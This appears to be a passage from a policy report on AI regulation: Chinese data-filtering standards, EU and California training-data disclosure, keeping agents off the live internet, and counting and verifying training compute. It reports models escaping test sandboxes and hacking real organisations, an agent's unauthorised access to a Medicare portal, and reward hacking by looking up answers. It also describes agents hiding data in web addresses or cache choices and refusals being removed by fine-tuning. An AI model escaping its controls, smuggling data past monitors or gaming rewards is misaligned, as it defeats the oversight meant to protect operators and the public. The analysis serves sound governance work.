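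The company must also filter all of its data before training. The standard recommends that it check the result by examining at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, at least 96% of which should be clean. It should then use software to test at least 10% of the total, and at least 98% of that sample should be clean.

China's standards list 29 categories of prohibited content, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, discrimination, pornography, and violating copyright or privacy. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that the standards reflect Chinese leaders' concern that AI will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The categories do not mention biological data.

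A percentage limit suits content that does harm in proportion to its quantity, such as insults that a model might learn to imitate, but not material that could be dangerous in just a few documents. A sample of 4,000 documents can estimate a 4% share to within about 0.6 percentage points. But if one document in a million contained hazardous instructions, the sample would have only a 0.4% chance of including any, and the dataset could pass with all of them still in it. To keep out rare material, a developer has to search the entire dataset for it or avoid the sources that contain it.

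It is also unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), a commercial catalogue page, lists it as a recommended national standard rather than a mandatory one, but officials can use it when they register and test AI services, so companies may feel they have to comply. CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese developers are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly. A companion standard could make compliance easier to check. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, it requires companies to label every data sample with information about its source.

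### Disclosure in the European Union and California

Disclosure rules can show outsiders what data developers used, though they don't forbid any. The EU requires developers of all general-purpose models on its market, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training data by the time they release the model, using the European Commission's form. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. A developer that publishes no summary, or an inadequate one, risks the same fines as for breaking the AI Act's other rules on these models.

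The form covers every stage of training and requires different amounts of detail for different sources:

- **Public datasets:** the developer names each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and describes the others in general terms.
- **Websites:** the developer lists the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from them. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
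- **Licensed data:** the developer says only whether it has licences and what types of data they cover.
- **Users' data:** the developer says whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services.
- **Synthetic data:** the developer names the models that produced it, if they are on the market, and describes any others.

The Commission designed the form mainly to help people, especially copyright holders, exercise their legal rights, and to protect trade secrets. Developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works. But the form includes a question about how they removed illegal content, and the section on synthetic data could reveal distillation from a competitor's model.

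California's AB 2013, whose text appears in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), has applied since 1 January 2026. It has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers small developers, including those that substantially modify another company's system. Developers must publish a twelve-item summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, when it collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those built for national defence and available only to federal agencies.

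Developers must also give the number of "data points", though general ranges are enough. The law does not define a data point, so one company could count documents and another could count tokens. The figures would then be even less useful than the EU's ranges as a measure of size.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it argued that datasets are trade secrets, valuable because competitors cannot see them. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company also brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, and that a district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. On appeal, California argued that the summaries give consumers facts they need to choose between products, which would make them ordinary commercial speech that the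 state may regulate (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of greater transparency. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November 2026, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Both rules are poorly suited to biosecurity because neither specifically requires developers to disclose hazardous data. A developer could truthfully report that it used licensed scientific datasets without revealing that they included experiments on more transmissible viruses. Regulators could add a confidential question about BDL-3 and BDL-4 data to learn which models need closer testing without publicly revealing where to find the data.

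The EU form also leaves out material that a model looks up while running, unless the model learns from it. A developer could therefore describe its training data completely without mentioning documents the model reads online every day.

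## The case for keeping models off the live internet

Leaving hazardous documents out of the training data achieves less if the finished model can look them up. A live connection also lets an agent act on other people's computers. Some people therefore want limits on what models can connect to, at least while developers are training and testing them.

### Why supporters want isolation

An agent without an internet connection can damage only what is inside its sandbox. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said in a single summer that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Many researchers at such companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

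Isolating a model does not require predicting what it can do. As long as it stays sealed, a sandbox would contain even a small, skilled hacking model that compute thresholds and capability tests had missed.

Supporters also want the limit enforced outside the model. An agent may ignore or bypass guardrails in its own software, so *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues that the network should control what the agent can reach. The paper draws on Ethane, an earlier design in which a central controller sets the rules for a whole network and simple switches enforce them. Such rules work only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces them.

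AI companies have tended to rely on other AI systems rather than network isolation. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost exclusively on AI to monitor and restrain models in tests, according to Johnson, because there is too much data for people to read. An AI monitor can misjudge what an agent is doing. Isolating the network doesn't depend on such judgments, though the network may have flaws that the agent can exploit.

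Developers have their own reasons to limit internet access during training. An agent that earns a reward for finishing a task may look up the answer instead of working it out, which is a form of reward hacking. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's training sandboxes, which include network controls partly to prevent this. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports switching off network access wherever possible. A rule limiting access during training would therefore require some of what careful developers already do.

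An internet connection can also leak secrets. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that agents often handle sensitive information, which can leave through channels that look harmless. Only some of the agent products it examined had even basic network filtering.

### Degrees and stages of access

A rule could name one of five degrees of access:

1. **None.** The model works only with what its sandbox contains.
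2. **An offline cache.** It can also search stored copies of web pages.
3. **Approved sites.** It can contact the real sites on a list, called an allowlist, and no others.
4. **Read-only browsing.** It can open any public page but cannot log in, post or submit forms.
5. **Full access.** It can use accounts and payments, so it can send email, rent servers or buy goods.

More access usually means more risk, but an agent with an account on one approved site could do more harm by publishing malicious code there than by reading the entire public web.

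Read-only browsing is also hard to define. A filter can allow requests that fetch a page and block those that submit data. But every fetch includes a web address, and an agent can write information into the address for the site's owner to read. Some badly built sites also change or delete records when a visitor opens a link.

The benefits and risks of a given degree of access depend on who is using the model and why. The table gives an example of what each combination would allow.

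| Access | Training | Testing | Use inside the company | Public product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mathematics, or coding with preinstalled software | Hacking tests on simulated targets | Work on files the company supplies | A chatbot without search |
| Offline cache | Practice at searching stored pages | Search tests that others can repeat exactly | Literature searches that may miss new papers | Answers with sources but no breaking news |
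| Approved sites | Downloads of software packages | Tests on sites whose owners have agreed | Coding with chosen suppliers' services | Search limited to vetted publishers |
| Read-only browsing | Practice on live pages, where the agent may find the answers | Tests of research on current events | Technical and market research | A search assistant |
| Full access | Practice with real accounts, where mistakes affect strangers | The most realistic tests, with the same danger | Agents that rent servers or email suppliers | Agents that shop, book and pay |

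Limits on internet access are easiest to justify during training and testing, when developers know least about a model. Internal use is a harder case. The model may be the company's most capable, and no outsider is watching it, but employees want it for research and engineering that needs a connection.

A limit on public products would burden users the most and be the hardest to apply. An agent that runs on a customer's laptop uses the customer's network. The developer can restrict the tools it supplies, but the customer may add others.

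### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term for AI, and say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them.

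The agencies ask organisations to limit agents' network access, "via a strict allowlist where possible", and to send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. Agents should have only the access their tasks require. The agencies also ask organisations to block ways for an agent to copy a model's parameters or run a model unmonitored, to be able to cut an agent off quickly, and to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls.

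The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits, even if no outsider is affected. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have led to one. An agent that worked around its allowlist could therefore cause an incident without damaging anything. But if a malicious web page had tricked the agent into doing so, the agencies would treat the action as instructed by an attacker and would not count it as a control incident. A law on internet access would probably have to cover both cases, since the agent reaches the forbidden site either way.

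On 12 November, Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), issued narrower guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on tests of models' hacking skills and of their use in cyber defence. It concentrates on tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or in which testers have weakened a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. ASD advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, issue credentials that expire quickly and rehearse emergency shutdowns. It also advises them not to rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

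That guidance excludes agents in everyday use. ASD (2026) had advised organisations in July to isolate those agents, strictly control how they interact with other systems and keep comprehensive logs.

### No binding limit so far

As of December 2026, no law or bill appears to set a binding limit on models' access to the internet. The California and New York laws focus on safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU's AI Act uses tool access to help decide which models pose systemic risk, but does not restrict that access.

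The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, lists what a large developer's safety framework must cover, including risk thresholds, the security of parameters and decisions about internal use. The list does not include network access, but the Commerce Department, which would write minimum requirements for the frameworks, might be able to add it.

The bill would also require developers to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model, but it does not define the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post by a writer who is not a lawyer, interprets it to include every escape from a sandbox, even a harmless one. On that reading, the requirement would give developers a strong reason to secure their sandboxes but would not specify how.

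The AI Kill Switch Act also deals mainly with what happens after something goes wrong. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill would require officials to consider making companies able to disable or restrict a system's capabilities, which could include web browsing. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a company without the required shutdown controls could owe up to $2 million a day. The bill's definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it is unclear whether that exclusion would cover an agent that escaped from a test into a real company's systems.

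Two broader American proposals would control whether companies can build or release a model. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Either proposal could lead to rules on internet access later. Progress has been slow in the House, where eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

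Australia may be closest to a binding rule. Its government announced a law on 10 November in response to an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to a Medicare data portal in June. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly report incidents. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the companies would also have to conduct risk assessments. The announced duties do not mention internet access, although "security controls" could easily include isolation.

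### How a rule could measure compliance

Terms such as "strict allowlist" and "monitored gateway" are clear enough for advice, but a binding rule would have to define them more precisely.

Developers usually enforce an allowlist by giving the sandbox no direct route to the internet. Every request goes through a proxy, a program that checks it against a list of rules. In *Avalon-M1*, the rules can allow or deny a request based on the site, the path within the site and whether the request fetches or sends data. Ready-made lists cover common software sources, and the proxy blocks everything else. DeepSeek sets permissions for each task, so it can, for example, let an agent use PyPI, the main library of Python packages, while blocking NPM, a similar library for JavaScript.

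Proxies differ in how much of an agent's traffic they can inspect. SplitBench, the testing system described in *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), checks where a connection goes but not what it carries, so approving a site gives the agent access to everything on it. The Avalon-M1 proxy inspects the contents of the encrypted connection, so on a code-sharing site it could allow downloads from one project and block all uploads. A rule that only required agents to use approved sites would treat the two systems as equally strict.

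A regulator could require a record of every outgoing request, including its time, destination and type, the model that made it, and whether the proxy let it through. The log could show what share of runs had each degree of access and how many requests reached a site that was not on the approved list. The number of blocked requests is harder to interpret, because a high number might mean that an agent was trying to get around the restrictions, or only that an installed program kept checking for updates.

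A log also misses traffic that takes another route. AI companies often offer web search that runs on their own servers. An agent in a sealed sandbox could ask the model provider to run a web search, and the sandbox's proxy would record only a message to the model. SplitBench blocks this route by default. A legal definition of internet access would have to include searches that another system runs for the model.

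Good logs do not prove that a model's internet access is restricted. The Avalon-M1 proxy has an audit mode that records what a policy would block without blocking it. Developers can use this mode to test a new allowlist without breaking their tasks, but a company that left it on would have complete records without restricting access.

Coding agents often need to download packages from the internet, but those packages may contain the answer to the task. For example, if an agent has to fix a bug, a package library may already offer the fixed version. *Avalon-M1* therefore advises writing each access policy for the task, not just for the site.

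Developers can avoid part of the problem by downloading what the agent needs before it starts. In Avalon-M1, the setup software can have broader access than the agent. Before the agent runs its first command, the system closes every connection opened under the broader policy. A rule could apply its limits only from that point on.

Whether a cache that is refreshed daily counts as offline depends on what triggers its requests to outside servers. If separate software copies a fixed set of pages every night, the model never contacts an outside system. If the cache fetches a missing page whenever the model asks for it, the model effectively has live access, because its request reaches a real server and can carry information there. The same is true of a local package library that downloads each package on demand. A model that chooses which pages to copy the next night is an intermediate case,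 because it could still hide a message in its choices, but the message would get out a day late.

The age of cached pages matters more when a rule is meant to keep hazardous documents from the model, because a document posted yesterday could be in today's cache. Such a rule would need a filter or a minimum age for pages, which a rule meant only to protect outside systems would not need.

Developers give unreleased models to other organisations for testing, and those organisations may run their own sandboxes. The US agencies' advice is for anyone who trains or evaluates a powerful agent. The FRONTIER Act puts its main duties on developers and does not count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as deployment.

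A rule that bound only developers or only testers could leave a gap, because testers can make mistakes and developers can hand their models to careless testers. The law could make whoever runs the sandbox responsible for its connections, and require the developer to inspect the sandbox first and receive the logs. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers could also cut off access if something went wrong, but one that has handed over the parameters would depend on the tester to do so.

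### Why the rule cannot bind users of open-weight models

All of these controls are in the software and network around a model. The parameters contain no internet connection that a developer could remove. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a computer with internet access and write a short program that passes the model's requests to a browser. If the developer has trained the model to refuse, the user can often remove the refusal by fine-tuning.

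The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that the company Reflection built for coding and agentic work. Reflection could control network access in its own training sandboxes, but it cannot control network access for copies that other people run. Beam has about 501 billion parameters. The model supports a compressed four-bit format, in which they take up roughly 250 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

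A government could ban connecting such a model to the internet, but it would have trouble finding violators because an agent's web requests can look much like those of any other program. The AI Kill Switch Act includes no such ban. It covers large companies that offer their systems through a hosted service or similar channel, and exempts systems provided only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

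Regulators could still require developers to keep an open-weight model off the internet while they train and test it, which would protect against accidents before release. They could also impose conditions on large cloud companies that host the model for customers. Neither measure would do much to stop someone from deliberately connecting a downloaded copy, so a government worried about that would have to decide whether to let the developer release the weights at all.

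### Objections to isolation

A model that cannot go online has no information about events after its training data ends, unless someone supplies newer documents. This can make its answers wrong in medicine, law or computer security, where a recent warning or court decision may matter more than all earlier sources. A cache updated every night would solve much of this problem, but it would not be enough for tasks that need current information about prices, available appointments or an attack in progress.

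Isolation can also make tests less realistic. Real websites change without warning, contain instructions meant to trick agents, and respond to what a visitor does, while stored pages do not. The International AI Safety Report found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a model may recognize a simulated internet as a test. A developer could then release an agent that behaved well in its sandbox without knowing how it would behave outside.

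Supporters can answer that testers could widen a model's access in stages. They could begin with simulated sites, move to a few real ones whose owners have agreed, and open more of the web as evidence of safety builds up. Some unexpected problems would still appear only after release, but the developer would already have ruled out many of the worst.

The loss of usefulness is a stronger objection to rules for public products. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people should ordinarily be able to use online services through agents they have authorised. It contends that agents could do a great deal for their users, but websites restrict them with rules designed for older kinds of bots. The argument is mainly about websites, but it would apply at least as strongly to a law that kept every agent offline.

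Switching off the network costs almost nothing, while selective access is expensive, especially for small developers, because they have to build a proxy, maintain stored copies of the web, write policies for thousands of tasks and read the logs. A large company can spread that work over many models, so detailed rules would plausibly favour large laboratories, though there seems to be little data on how much. Governments could reduce this advantage by funding a shared web cache and package library, or by accepting standard policies that any developer could copy.

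*Congress moves at tech pace* argues that nobody can make a networked environment truly secure. If so, an allowlist leaves fewer ways out but doesn't eliminate them. The US agencies assume something similar when they tell organisations to expect agents to find mistakes in the controls. This is a good reason to keep the most dangerous tests on machines with no outside connection.

### Alternatives to isolation

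A regulator could limit what an agent does online without a person's approval. For example, an agent might read any page but need permission to spend money, publish something, change a password or run code on another machine. The rule could also cap how long the agent works or how much it spends before someone checks on it. ASD recommends that organisations give agents more autonomy only as they gain confidence in them.

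Capped autonomy preserves most of the value of search and suits public products better than a ban does. But people who approve hundreds of routine requests may stop reading them. Approval also has to happen outside the agent's control. An agent that holds the password to an account can make a purchase without approval unless its own software stops it. If a separate system holds the password and releases it only after approval, the agent would have to break into that system to skip the approval.

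Agents could also identify themselves to the websites they visit. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes that an agent disclose whom it acts for and why. Websites would disclose how they treat agents, and would have to justify restrictions by pointing to actual or reasonably expected harm. A bank could then accept an agent that a customer had authorised and refuse an anonymous one, and the victim of an accident would know whom to contact.

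However, identifying agents depends on the cooperation of the agents and their users. An agent that has escaped from a test has no reason to identify itself, and someone who uses an open-weight model for crime can leave the label off. Websites could refuse all agents without a verified identity, but they would first have to recognise them as agents, and stricter checks would burden human visitors who want to stay anonymous.

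## How training compute is counted and checked

Compute thresholds are hard for outsiders to check because the people who know how many operations went into a model are usually the ones who trained it. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, accepts totals based on either the model's design or the hardware used to train it.

### Counting from the model

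For many language models, developers can use the familiar rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Every pass over the same text counts, so one of the Commission's examples reaches about 10 trillion tokens from 61 billion tokens of text.

The 6 is the number of operations the chips do per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, they make a prediction by multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, they work out how to adjust the model. Calculating how each parameter contributed to the error takes two more operations, and passing the error back to the previous layer takes another two. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so it takes about two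 operations per parameter for each token.

The formula overestimates training compute for a mixture-of-experts model if it counts every parameter, because the model uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about right. Counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well above the EU's 10^25 threshold. The European Commission defines the formula's parameter count as the total and recommends the formula only for "some dense large language models", which use all their parameters for every token. It gives no version for other designs, but developers may use any method that is accurate enough.

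The formula also underestimates compute for long passages, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it. The Commission says this work is negligible if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once, a test that practically every language model passes. The 2020 scaling-laws paper that the guidelines cite uses a much stricter test, which replaces the parameter count with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a model with a width of 8,192, typical of about 70 billion parameters, passages of 8,000 tokens add about 8% to the total, and passages of 128,000 tokens more than double it. Developers usually train on such long passages only briefly, so the effect on a whole run is often small.

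### Counting from the hardware

A developer can also start from the chips:

training compute = chips × top speed × utilisation × time

If 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, run at 40% utilisation for 30 days (2.592 million seconds), they perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. Training the 70-billion-parameter model above on these chips would take about 18 days. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

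Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers to check. At 38% instead of 40%, the same chips would perform 9.85 × 10^24 operations and stay below the European threshold. The European Commission assumes 50% in its examples, whereas Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training. In one example, the Commission estimates that an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours used about 10^23 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the total would be 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the EU's threshold for general-purpose models.

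The two methods can also give different totals because chips do work that the formula doesn't count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight, an increase of a third. The Commission lets developers leave this repeated work out, so a developer who counts from the hardware should subtract it.

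A compute estimate can also be wrong if it uses a chip's speed for the wrong number format. An Nvidia H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who trains in 8 bits but calculates compute from the chip's 16-bit peak speed, with a utilisation figure measured for 8 bits, would report about half the true total.

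The Commission allows an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 without breaking the accuracy rule. Developers must document their assumptions. Those who notify the Commission must give the total to two significant figures, even though the estimate may be less precise than that.

These errors matter little for a model far from a threshold. The larger disagreements are about which operations to count.

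### What belongs in the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission tells developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gives examples of what to include and exclude. For the lower threshold of 10^23, it counts only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, covers the subject in a single sentence, which counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification".

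Both therefore include post-training. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting pre-training alone. They pointed out that scaling laws described only pre-training compute, that fine-tuning added at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, and that developers would have to measure again after every small change. The argument that fine-tuning adds little has weakened as companies have spent more on reinforcement learning. The concern about repeated measurement still partly applies in Europe, where everything the original developer does after the start of pre-training counts as part of the same model. A model can cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold months after its release, so its developer has to keep counting.

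The bill defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the parameters. Neither change has to involve training, so the definition does little to show which operations to add to the compute count. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

Synthetic data makes a bigger difference. The Commission counts the operations used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly available, including data the developer discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the operations for all 100 count. Operations used to generate publicly available synthetic data don't count, because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

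When a developer distils a "teacher" model into a "student", the Commission counts the compute the teacher used to generate the student's training data, if that data stays private, but not the compute used to train the teacher. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call this omission the "distillation loophole". They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 excludes the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used as a teacher. The Commission's draft guidelines at the time counted the teacher's training compute, but the final version, published in July 2025, does not.

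There is a reasonable case for the change. A company may use one teacher model to train 20 student models, and adding the teacher's full training compute to each student's total would count the same operations 20 times. The teacher may also be subject to the systemic-risk rules. But a student can gain much of the teacher's ability, and regulators could miss that student if its own compute total is low.

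The Commission leaves out compute that helps only through what people learn from it, such as compute used for exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. By the same reasoning, a developer could leave out a failed pre-training run if it discarded the resulting parameters. If the developer restarted from a saved copy of the model, the operations that produced that copy would still count. Casper and colleagues would count discarded work too, because a company that wants a low total could label useful work as failed. They exempt work done only to reduce societal risks, such as removing images of child abuse from the data, so that the threshold does not discourage it. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that outsiders could audit.

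Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the parameters of several versions. The Commission counts the compute used to train each set of parameters, and does the same when a developer starts training from an existing model's parameters. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention merging, though its phrase "preceding foundation model" seems to cover a developer who continues training one earlier model.

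### One model, three totals

Suppose a company trains the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example using its own unreleased teacher model, which has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 3.6 trillion tokens of private data, most of which the company discards. The company also abandons one training run because of a software fault. The table gives each amount of compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

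| Activity | Compute | EU guidelines | FRONTIER Act | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2.9 | Counts | Not mentioned | Counts |
| The abandoned run | 1.5 | Probably does not count | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training the teacher | 21.6 | Does not count | Not mentioned | Counts |
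| **Total** | | **10.4** | **At least 7.5** | **33.5** |

The European total is just above the threshold of 10 only because of the synthetic data. If the company published that data before training on it, the exemption for public data would seem to apply, and the total would fall to 7.5 with no change to the model. Casper and colleagues anticipated a similar trick, in which a developer openly releases part of its work to avoid counting it. They would generally exempt free public resources, but suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released within about six months before the project began.

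All three totals are far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. The bill does not mention synthetic data, however, and for a project ten times as large in every respect, that omission could determine whether the model was covered.

Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and money, either of which would trigger the rules. Text written by a model takes a lot of compute but can be cheap, while text written by human experts is expensive but takes almost no compute. With only one threshold, a developer could lower its total by choosing the kind of data that counts less toward it.

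### When another company changes the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For an original trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model, which is the figure Pinsent Masons gave, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

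The Commission chose a relative limit because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would have treated identical changes differently depending on the model's size. The second company's duties on documentation, copyright and data summaries cover only its own changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce the risks of the new version.

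The rule leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 would trigger the stricter duties if one company had done all the work. But the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so it would normally not become responsible, and the first company does not have to count changes that others make on their own behalf. The Commission could still designate the model. The one-third figure is also only a guide to whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the actual test.

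The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model adds the compute used in later changes to that of the original run, so even a small amount of fine-tuning on a model above 10^26 would produce another frontier model. It is less clear whether the company that did the fine-tuning would count as a "frontier developer", because the bill requires a developer to have trained the model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. Officials could read this as the developer's own compute or as the combined total.

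### Checking what developers report

Regulators currently learn these totals mainly from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify reported compute or detect runs that developers had failed to report. The Commission can now fine developers, but CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those discussions fall short.

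An auditor could start by comparing the compute a developer reports with the compute implied by its hardware records. If the developer says that its model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP but its records show 10,000 chips busy for 30 days at 40% utilisation, about 4 × 10^24 operations are unaccounted for. The developer might have used them for experiments, another model or extra training that it left out of its report.

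Cloud companies' billing records provide some of the evidence, and the companies often track power use and network traffic too. The 30-day run would appear in the billing records as 7.2 million chip-hours. Without knowing the utilisation, the cloud company could calculate only an upper limit of 2.6 × 10^25 operations, but this would be enough to prompt a question. Under one proposal, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

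Cloud companies' records do not cover developers that own their data centres, and no single cloud company can see what a customer rents from its competitors. Governments could require cloud companies to verify who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, much as banks do. This would make it easier to combine the records, though doing so would still require cooperation between companies and across borders.

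Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified training correctly 95% of the time across ten model designs. Nobody was trying to deceive the software in those tests, and researchers have not systematically tested how it performs when a customer disguises training as other work. Electricity meters provide a cruder check, because a large training run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks. A climate simulation can do the same, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

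### Meters inside the chips

A chip that counted its own operations would remove much of the guesswork about utilisation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three designs:

- **Existing counters.** The H100 already tracks operations, memory use and power so that engineers can find faults. This is the cheapest option, but the owner can reach the counters through the chip's built-in software, and Nvidia did not design them to resist tampering.
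- **Many small locks.** Thousands of security circuits across the chip would each permit a limited amount of computation until they received a new licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but no single protective case could enclose them.
- **A separate guard processor.** A second processor in a tamper-resistant case would monitor all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. One case is easier to protect, but if an attacker broke into it, the whole system would fail. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

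The paper suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and developing the guard processor for treaties. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would take another four years to become common enough. Existing chips would still lack the new hardware. Even a perfect meter would measure only how many operations a chip performed, so someone would still have to determine which model those operations trained and whether they belonged in that model's total.

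### Inspecting known sites and finding hidden ones

Inspectors could answer some of those questions on site by watching the hardware with tamper-proof cameras, measuring power and network traffic from outside the chips, and rerunning part of a declared job. For a rerun, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspectors would choose two consecutive copies, repeat the training between them on the declared data, and check whether the resulting parameters nearly matched those of the later copy. Repeating 1% of a run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $63,000 at $1 for every 10^18 operations. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a regime technically sufficient for known facilities, partly because inspectors could cut the power if the other checks left doubts.

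Hidden facilities are a harder problem. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They have located only about 15% of the 20.2 million in specific facilities, although that search covered just the largest sites. Much of the rest probably belongs to ordinary companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

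Cooling equipment makes large data centres recognisable in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner who deliberately hid a site could keep even 10,000 to 100,000 chips from being noticed, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

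They consider it more practical to track new chips from the factory onwards. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Tracking would not find chips hidden before it began.

### Training spread over many sites

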